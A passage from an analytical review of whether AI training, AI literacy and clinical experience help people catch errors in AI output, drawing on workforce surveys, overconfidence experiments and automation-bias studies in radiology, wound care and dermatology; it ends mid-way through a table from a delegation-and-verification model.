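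Younger workers were more likely to overrate their AI abilities, though. RMIT Online estimated that 21% of Generation Z did so, compared with 8% of boomers, and 38% of Generation Z said that training wasn't worth the time. Critical evaluation of outputs was among the largest shortfalls at every age, and these shortfalls were worse among younger workers. RMIT Online sells courses, so it has an interest in finding such shortfalls. The scores also come from a survey rather than from work with known errors, so they don't establish that younger workers miss more mistakes.

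The professional services firm PwC polled 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions for its 2026 workforce survey. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026), the share using AI at work rose by ten percentage points in a year to 64%, while the share with access to the learning and development they need fell from 59% to 51%. The question about access covered learning in general, so the drop doesn't measure AI training specifically. Access was lowest, at under 40%, among the 56% of workers PwC calls the "engine room", whose skills are less scarce and who are further behind on AI. PwC defined this group partly by its weak AI skills, so it is hard to know whether poor access to training held these workers back or whether employers train the people who are already ahead.

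Surveys in different countries asked different questions, so their results can't be compared fairly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports that nearly half of office workers in Canada had received no employer guidance on safe AI use, but such guidance is largely about data security. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports that 23% of respondents to a British survey by the consultancy EY said they had received "significant" AI training or education at work. Australia's 48% counted any formal training, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that British employers lag behind.

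None of these surveys gives training rates by sex or level of education. The closest information comes from a UK government overview of one sector. Workshop participants said AI courses tend to be highly technical and assume coding or engineering experience, which shuts out people from other backgrounds. Experts consulted for the overview thought older workers got too little support.

The word "training" also covers courses that may not teach people to check AI output. Canadian HR Reporter describes a module at Sophos, a cybersecurity company, that asks employees to rethink their meetings with the help of AI summaries and video recaps. The module may save everyone hours, and anyone who takes it has had AI training, but they may still not notice when a summary leaves out a decision.

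### Are the least trained also the least checked?

If the people with the least training also checked AI output the least, errors would be concentrated in their work. None of these surveys reports checking separately for trained and untrained workers, so they can't show whether this happens. Comparing the surveys gives only hints, and these don't point to a single overlooked group.

In DSIT's survey, mid-sized businesses were the least likely to report at least some human input or checking, at 77%, compared with 87% of both the largest and the smallest. Yet medium-sized firms were among the most likely to tell ONS they were training staff. The two surveys were a year apart and asked different questions, but they don't support the idea that firms that train more also check more.

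The kind of risk seems to differ with age. Older workers have had less training than younger workers, but fewer of them overestimate what they can do with AI, and people who doubt their own ability have a reason to ask someone else. These figures do not show which group passes on more errors.

Seniority also affects whether anyone else reviews a person's work. A junior analyst's AI-assisted report usually goes to a manager before anyone acts on it, whereas a director's memo may go straight to the people who carry it out. RMIT Online notes that older employees with low AI literacy hold a disproportionate share of top roles. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves. This doesn't prove that executives leave AI output unchecked, but if they do check less,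 fewer people are in a position to catch what they miss.

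## Whether knowing about AI helps people catch its errors

AI training makes human review safer only if people who know more about AI also catch more of its mistakes. Knowledge could help, since someone who has learned that language models invent references has a reason to look references up. But people who know a lot about AI are often at ease with it, which could make them less watchful. The main studies on both sides measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, which is a weakness.

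### Students who say they check

The best evidence for AI literacy comes from research on student writing. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates at a US public research university and interviewed 14 of them. The students rated 20 statements about how they use language models for academic writing from 1 to 7. Hossain assigned each student to the type of reliance whose statements they agreed with most.

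| Type | What the student reports doing | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Uses AI deliberately, checks its facts against reliable sources and stays in control of the text | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Uses AI for limited mechanical jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | Develops the text with AI over several rounds of prompts | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Puts AI's suggestions into the draft with little revision | 4.5% |

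Students who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to be Strategic. With each additional point on the seven-point literacy score, the odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic fell to about a ninth (odds ratio 0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37), though this estimate is very imprecise because only 17 students were Dependent. The odds of being Dialogic rather than Strategic fell to a quarter, and the odds of being Instrumental rather than Strategic fell to a little over a third.

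The ninefold figure is also easy to misread. The literacy score combines what students say they know about AI with how much they have used it, and Hossain's statistical model also includes use as a separate predictor. The study's averages are consistent with a score that weights the two parts equally. If so, a student whose use stays the same has to gain two points in knowledge to raise the combined score by one. Each point of knowledge then multiplies the odds of being Dependent by √0.11, or about 0.33, a threefold reduction.

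Students reported more checking if they said they understood AI, but less if they had used it a lot. With the combined score held constant, one more point of past use multiplied the odds of being Dependent by 6.8. That extra point also raises the combined score by half a point, which lowers the odds, so the net effect is 6.8 × √0.11, or a little more than a doubling.

All of this is based on what students say about themselves. One statement in the knowledge part is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and the statements that define a Strategic user include one about verifying facts. A student who thinks of herself as careful will agree with both, even if she has never caught an error. The Strategic group also seems to include students who hardly use AI. Of the 361 students who answered an open question, 13% said they avoid AI on principle, and Hossain notes that the rating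 scale recorded such students as mild Strategic users.

All 14 students interviewed had come across citations that AI had made up, and most of those who checked had taught themselves how by trial and error. One mechanical engineering student said he tries to disprove the AI's answers and goes back to the textbook. Besides knowing that AI makes mistakes, he knows which textbook to open and can follow it.

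### Guessing one's own score

The best-known evidence against AI literacy concerns how accurately people judge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require no legal knowledge. Each problem appeared next to a chat window with GPT-4o (May 2024 version), and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved.

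A second experiment added a group without AI and promised participants extra money if their estimates were accurate.

| | Problems solved (of 20) | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with GPT-4o (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with GPT-4o (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

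GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, getting nearly a third of the problems wrong, and people using it did slightly worse than if they had copied every answer. They also greatly overestimated their scores. AI raised both people's scores and their estimates, but people without it overestimated by the same margin.

What did change was who misjudged themselves. Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate their scores by far more than strong performers do, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues modelled it by giving each person a skill θ and assuming that

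share of problems solved = Φ(θ)

share the person thinks they solved = Φ((θ + b) / σ),

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion. A positive b means that people generally overestimate themselves. When σ is above 1, people know little about their own skill and their guesses drift towards the middle of the scale, which raises the guesses of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones. In the second experiment, b was 0.75 and σ was 1.53 without AI, compared with 0.63 and 1.13 with it. Putting those values into the formula gives the following estimates.

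| Problems solved (of 20) | Estimate without AI | Estimate with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 17.0 | 18.1 |

The shift was about one problem in 20, so Fernandes and colleagues put it strongly when they conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears with AI. The second row matters more for oversight, because strong reasoners are the people an employer would want as checkers, and they overrated themselves by about two problems with AI, compared with about one without it.

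Much of participants' misjudgement of their own scores seems to have come from overestimating the AI. After the first experiment, they guessed that GPT-4o alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems, four more than it did. Anyone who believed this and mostly copied its answers would expect to score about 17. The size of the error therefore depends on how many problems the model solves. If people made the same guess while copying from a model that solves 19, they would underestimate their own scores.

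At the end of the first experiment, participants rated their AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only 4% of the variation. Someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant. Headlines have emphasized the result, though, and in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

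The critical appraisal part of the questionnaire, which comes closest to checking, had an even weaker correlation with overestimation, at 0.10 in the first experiment (which could be chance) and 0.14 in the second. The more important result for human review may be that AI literacy had no clear relation to the number of problems people solved. The correlations for the questionnaire's three parts ran from −0.06 to 0.12, and all of them could be due to chance. If AI-literate people had caught more of GPT-4o's wrong answers, they should have solved more problems.

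People could get their overall estimate wrong and still know which of their answers were doubtful, which would be more useful to a checker. Participants knew this only to a limited extent. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 on average when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. If a right answer and a wrong answer by the same person were picked at random, there was a 62% chance that the person was surer of the right one, compared with 50% for guesswork. People without AI did no better, at 61%. If confidence follows a bell curve, a person at the 62% level who rechecked the fifth of her answers she was least sure of would re-examine about 28% of her errors, compared with 20% if she picked answers at random.

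People do not always overestimate how well they did. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups, one of which worked without AI, estimated how many items they had solved on a short test. Every group's average estimate was too low, by 0.9 items without AI and 0.5 with ordinary AI help, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

### Why a fluent answer feels right

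When people work through a problem unaided, they usually notice when they get stuck, which is a sign that their answer may be wrong. A chatbot removes this sign because it answers hard questions as quickly and smoothly as easy ones, so the reader never struggles. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in recent research, especially among novices, who then accept answers they might otherwise have checked.

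Explanations can add to the problem, because following an argument feels much like confirming it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a 301-person experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In signal detection terms, the longer explanations made people less inclined to reject outputs (a higher c) but did not change how well they told right outputs from wrong ones (d′). The checker in the earlier invented example caught 10 of 20 wrong outputs and rejected 8 of 80 right ones. If more fluent explanations raised her c by 0.4, she would catch about 7 wrong outputs and reject about 4 right ones. Three more errors would get through, but her overall accuracy would rise from 82 to 83 correct decisions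 out of 100, so neither she nor her manager could detect the problem from that figure.

Koch also describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI stopped helping, and immediate feedback on participants' answers reduced it but did not remove it. So someone who has used a very confident chatbot may later be too sure of her own judgement when checking something else.

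Not every explanation has this effect. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's sense of what they did and did not know. Those explanations let people see where the model's reasoning differed from their own.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberate reasoning. Their three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants, who made nearly 10,000 decisions according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people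 say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In a study reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than people who worked without AI. Participants in Berger and colleagues' study rejected 80% of the wrong advice they disagreed with, but they had already formed their own answers. People who ask a chatbot before thinking about the question have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

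Accepting an AI's answer without much thought can be reasonable, since a good model is right more often than most people are. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi tried to rule out this defence. They asked about visual details in films that AI models typically get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They also chose a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was usually wrong on these questions. Participants could answer or say that they didn't know.

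With the AI available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, according to The Next Web. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Some people who would have got the answer right by themselves asked the AI and got it wrong. People's average confidence was close to their accuracy without the AI, which suggests good calibration, but exceeded it by 67 points with the AI.

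Capraro and colleagues then tested whether paying people for right answers would make them more careful. The Next Web reports that payment raised accuracy among people who had the AI from 9% to 16%, still well below the accuracy of people without it. "I don't know" answers rose from 3% to 8%, but Capraro and colleagues report that payment had no statistically significant effect on them. The 44% is the wrong baseline for that 8%, because in the experiment that tested payment, only 17% of answers were "I don't know" when people had neither AI nor payment. Compared with that 17%, the AI still removed most "I don't know" answers, but the drop was far smaller than a comparison with the 44% would suggest.

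The experiment used a weak model, so its results are informative about behaviour but not about how much harm to expect. A current model would get more of these questions right, and people who asked it might well become more accurate. Participants also had no obvious reason to think that the AI was bad at film details. Someone who assumes that a chatbot knows the film thinks she now knows the answer, so she gives it. AI literacy should prevent this kind of mistake about what the AI can do. A person who knew that language models often fail on such details could have said "I don't know" without remembering anything about the film.

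### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Even if AI can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate, a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) suggests that less confident people are not necessarily better checkers. The survey asked 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. According to Koch's summary, workers who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their *own* abilities put more effort into evaluating and steering its output.

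The two kinds of confidence are easy to mix up because a lawyer who says "I'm good at using AI for contracts" may mean that she knows contracts and can see when a clause is wrong, or that the tool has always given her clauses that look fine. In Koch's interpretation, confidence helps people check outputs when it comes from real feedback on their competence, and undermines checking when it comes from the fluency of the output.

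Lee and colleagues collected self-reports about effort, so their results don't show whether the confident workers caught more errors. Self-confident people may also reject more advice, both good and bad. Koch cites a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their competence ignored AI advice they should have taken. Some confident workers may therefore be like the checker who, after being warned to trust the AI less, rejected more but judged no better.

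### Comfort with AI or knowledge of the subject

One explanation for these mixed results is that the literacy scales mostly measure how comfortable people are with AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to rate themselves on eight items, and grouped them into low (38 people), middle (58) and high (25) AI literacy. One item asks how often people use products such as ChatGPT and another asks whether they use AI skilfully in their daily work, so someone who uses AI heavily but never checks its output could land in the top group.

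Fifteen of the 121 participants agreed with the only negatively worded item, about *never* being alert to privacy and security issues, some of them probably because they misread it. Park and colleagues used a seven-item score for the bands, and on every remaining item agreement or a high rating counts as literacy. The bands cannot show whether literate people catch more errors, because participants chose between AI advisers on moral dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for an art residency, which have no right answer to compare the advice with.

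Hossain had a similar problem with the items on writing outcomes. Students rated how much they use AI to achieve outcomes such as better writing, and Strategic users gave the lowest ratings on every item. They averaged 2.4 out of 7 on writing quality, while Dependent users averaged 5.2. Strategic users gave AI less credit because they had let it do less, so their low ratings don't necessarily mean they wrote worse.

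Comfort could also explain the link between literacy and overconfidence in the LSAT experiments. Some people rate themselves highly on almost anything, including their technical understanding of AI and their score on a logic test. Those two ratings will correlate even if knowing about AI has no effect. The second experiment could have tested this, since people without AI also estimated their scores. If those with higher literacy ratings had overestimated more in that group too, using AI could not have been the reason. But Fernandes and colleagues gave the literacy questionnaire only to the group with AI.

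A second explanation is that AI literacy is useful, but only to people who can also judge the subject matter. Someone who knows how a language model works still has to solve an LSAT problem herself to see that GPT-4o's answer is wrong. In Aalto University's account, Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. Hossain cites a review by Zhai and colleagues that found people with less expertise in a subject were especially prone to trust wrong AI advice. Warschauer and colleagues similarly argue that students who write well without AI are better prepared to write with it.

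The film questions suggest a limit to this second explanation, because a person could have avoided the error there by knowing only about AI. A checker can use general knowledge of how models fail to decide which kinds of output to doubt, but not to identify which figure in a summary is wrong. This knowledge is most useful when a model fails often and in familiar ways, as with invented citations, and when the checker can look the matter up or decline to answer. If errors are rare and scattered, she has to recognise each one by its content.

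An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would have people take a test of their AI knowledge and rate it themselves, then check AI outputs in a subject they know and in one they don't, with errors planted in both. If the self-rating scales are the problem, test scores should predict d′ in both subjects, while self-ratings predict it in neither. If AI literacy helps only people who know the subject, test scores should predict d′ only in the familiar subject.

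The answer would affect whom an employer chooses to check AI outputs. If the scales are the problem, the hospital planning office could replace its questionnaire with a proper test and let the best scorers check AI summaries on any topic. If literacy depends on subject knowledge, a top scorer who has never worked with outpatient clinics could still accept the 12% figure, and the office would have to choose checkers who know the subject of each report.

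## Whether clinical experience protects against wrong AI advice

Medicine is a good field for testing whether knowing a subject helps people catch an AI's errors, because clinicians differ in the length and type of their training, and experts can agree on the right answer to many cases. More experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice less often, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the task.

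### Reading scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported on 27 radiologists who each graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

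| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong grade, the very experienced radiologists graded five or six correctly on average, and the inexperienced ones two or three. Inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they departed from right ones (20.3%), so their disagreement with the AI gave almost no indication of whether it had made a mistake. However, they may have rejected some wrong suggestions and then picked another wrong grade.

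The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so if the AI is usually right, overall accuracy would show little difference between a department's newest and most senior readers.

The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the damage from wrong advice, because the 80% comes from cases in which readers had just seen the right answer. Without AI, they might have scored below 80%.

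Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that experience gave much stronger protection among 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and edited by two radiologists, along with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates were wrong, typically by about 41 percentage points.

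Senior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong. Junior residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, and from 92% to 48% in the cancer cases. The odds of following wrong advice were about a tenth as high for seniors as for juniors (odds ratio 0.09), though this ratio is imprecise because there were only 20 participants (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). When the estimate was wrong, juniors chose the wrong next step about five times as often as seniors (41 of 75 cases compared with 8 of 75), a smaller gap than the odds ratio suggests.

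The fourth-year residents more likely did better because their task was easier to check than because they resist bad advice better than very experienced radiologists. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, so a low risk estimate next to a description of a suspicious mass would look wrong to anyone who had learned what such masses mean. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had to interpret the image themselves.

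When residents graded the findings correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still chose the next step that fitted the AI's mistake in 19.4% of cases. Lack of skill also contributed to the juniors' errors, as they graded only 44% of cancers correctly even when the risk estimate was right.

Unlike those two experiments, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared the same readers with and without AI, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature, such as a blood vessel that splits and rejoins, as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Without AI, the inexperienced group and the very experienced group each rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false marks, the inexperienced group's count fell to 7, while the very experienced group's stayed at 19. The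 groups were tiny, but the result suggests that experience can help people keep to a sound judgement they could already make on their own.

Experts seem to do worse when the AI overlooks something. As with omissions in clinical notes, nothing prompts them to look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

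### Nurses and doctors outside their specialty

A clinician can have decades of experience and still know little about a particular condition. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), tested 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany on photographs of chronic wounds. Participants judged whether the skin at the wound's edge was macerated, or softened by moisture, first in six photographs without help and then in six with an AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong half the time, and the researchers had not told participants that it could be wrong.

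Participants with a certificate in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without one. Nurses and physicians hardly differed, at 39% and 38%. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, gender, skill on the first six photographs and how useful participants found the system, the certificate lowered agreement by 12.5 percentage points and being a physician lowered it by 9. On these estimates, a nurse with the certificate would accept slightly fewer wrong recommendations than an otherwise similar physician without it.

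Not all of this agreement was deference, because anyone who ignored the AI and misjudged the photograph also counted as agreeing. The model explained only 24% of the variation between people, so a hospital that knew everyone's profession, certificate and test score would still often mispredict who would accept a bad recommendation.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same task, analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. It may share many participants with the first paper, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a right recommendation as with a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports this as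 a tenfold increase in *probability*, which would be possible only if people with wrong advice were right at most 10% of the time. If they were right 60% of the time, as the first paper suggests, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise that to 94%.

Experience and skill also mattered, but less than whether the AI's recommendation was right. Longer work experience multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.89, high accuracy without AI by 2.44, and a relevant qualification by 1.40. If these effects multiply, as they do in this kind of model, someone with all three advantages has about 6.5 times the odds of someone with none. That is still a smaller effect than getting a right recommendation instead of a wrong one. The gap also appears outside wound care. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested the correct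 diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to name the three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, with and without an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. By contrast, when 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation the AI gave. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI's explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form their opinion.

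That may be true, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and bad advice cannot make a wrong answer less accurate. They also underused good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although copying every suggestion would have given about 79%. The right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own.

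Xu and colleagues also gave this task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. The study counted participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. This definition also includes people who ignore the AI but know little dermatology. Someone who never looked at the AI's advice and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would still miss both or all three of the cases with wrong advice about three times out of four. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for the claim in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

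Beginners may have the most to gain and lose from AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students, who had not yet started clinical placements, a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's advice. Accuracy improved for 65 students, most of whom had started out weak, and worsened for 26. No comparison group reconsidered the case without the chatbot, so it may not have caused all of these changes.

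Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. But the students rated how much the AI influenced them, not whether it helped. A student who changed a right answer because of the AI would be correct to call it influential. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them if their second ranking was better than their first.

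### Knowing about AI and knowing medicine

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) compared experts with novices and consider rejecting good advice a bigger problem than accepting bad advice, as the title of their paper states (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*).

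One finding seems to show that familiarity with AI protects clinicians. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, recruited in August 2019. Each chose antidepressants for 17 written cases, 12 of which came with a simulated recommendation from a machine-learning system. A third of these recommendations were wrong. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

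However, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to choose worse drugs (a correlation of −0.19 between familiarity and score) and to be slightly more confident (0.13). Scores were based on the ratings of five specialists, who had judged each drug a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice for each patient. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a right one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Following every recommendation would have earned 0.667. Because two thirds of the recommendations were right, rejecting nearly all of them would mean losing more good advice than bad.

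Careless answers may also explain this result. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and paid each one with a $20 gift card. Of these participants, 44% described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for psychiatrists in 2019. Someone who ticked high ratings throughout and picked drugs carelessly would appear familiar with AI, confident and inaccurate, and would rarely agree with the recommendation. Participants who reported more familiarity also rated the recommendations more useful, even though they hardly used them, which fits this explanation.

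If the result is real, familiarity with AI and clinical training seem to protect people in different ways. Familiarity made clinicians more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. Training made them better at telling right advice from wrong, at least among the radiology residents. If a wrong next step is counted as rejecting right advice or accepting wrong advice, d′ is roughly 0.6 for the juniors and 2.6 for the seniors. No experiment here measured both kinds of knowledge well in the same people, so the contrast is inferred from separate studies.

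Knowing about AI may also offer limited protection, because people follow bad advice from humans too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it appeared to come from an AI or a human expert. In another trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

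### Planted errors and real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong far too often.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 30%, after ten correct suggestions |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, edited by radiologists | 50% |
| Kücking and colleagues (2024) | AI recommendations on wound photographs | 50% |
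| Jacobs and colleagues | Simulated AI | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Image classifiers | 17% for the public, about 21% for physicians |

Sánchez notes that the AI error rate in Dratsch's experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. If the AI were wrong on 300 of 1,000 mammograms and readers responded as they did in the experiment, inexperienced readers would give the wrong grade in 241 of those cases and very experienced readers in 164. If it were wrong on 20, the figures would be 16 and 11. An experiment with frequent planted errors therefore overstates both the total harm and the number of mistakes that experience prevents.

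It is less clear whether experiments also exaggerate the harm from each error. People may check less closely when errors are rare, so experiments with frequent errors could make them seem more careful than they are at work. But wrong answers in an experiment hurt nobody, and clinicians at work can often consult a patient's history or a colleague. The mix of cases in experiments is also unusual. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. A reader who expects so many cancers has more reason to believe an AI that flags one.

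The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in routine breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, is more reassuring. It randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and involved 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which a better reading might have caught earlier, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not separately report how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. They may have followed some of its errors, but any harm from this was too small to cancel out the benefit of its correct advice.

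An AI can help on average even if people follow many of its errors. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, advice with a written explanation from GPT-4V raised accuracy among members of the public by 13.4 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. If these effects stay the same, the AI improves accuracy on average as long as it is right more than about 61% of the time, although a person whose melanoma it calls harmless could still be worse off.

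Not all deployed systems are as good as the one in MASAI. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The planted error rates would have been too low for this tool. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from this how well a system works across a population. A senior doctor may correctly dismiss a dozen alerts without learning how many patients the system has missed.

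There is less evidence on deployed tools for nurses and general practitioners who work outside a specialty. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging tools, some of which could let other staff take on specialists' tasks. None of the studies tested whether the AI's explanations influenced clinicians' decisions. One system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes works without a specialist checking its results. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Its makers had to show that it was accurate enough by itself, which is sensible if nobody in the clinic can judge its output.

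Where clinicians do check, experience reduces the number of errors they accept, but by widely varying amounts. After wrong advice, very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave 32% fewer wrong grades than inexperienced ones. Holders of the wound-care certificate agreed with 36% fewer wrong recommendations than other participants, and senior residents made 80% fewer mistakes than juniors. A hospital that assigns checking to senior staff can expect them to help most when an AI's error contradicts something they can see and have learned to interpret. On the harder task of grading mammograms, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade after more than half of the wrong suggestions.

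## Why people who check poorly may also check less

In the experiments on clinicians, every participant had to look at every case. At work, people decide whether to give a task to an AI and how long to spend checking its output. Someone who is bad at finding errors gains little from checking, so she has less reason to do it. If such people do check less, people's catch rates will differ more at work than in a test.

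### The worker's choice

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, or delegate it to an AI and check the result as hard as she likes. If she detects an error, she redoes the task herself. The right-hand column gives the values in the paper's main example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that she delegates the task | Her choice, 0 to 1 |
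| s | Effort she puts into checking, which is also its cost | Her choice, 0 to 1 |
| α | Verification reliability: how well her effort turns into detected errors | 0 to 1 |
| β | Execution efficiency: how cheaply she does the task by hand | 0 to 1 |
| w | Chance that she gets the task right by hand | 0.75 |
| a | Chance that the AI gets it right | 0.65 |
| C | Her cost of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − β) |
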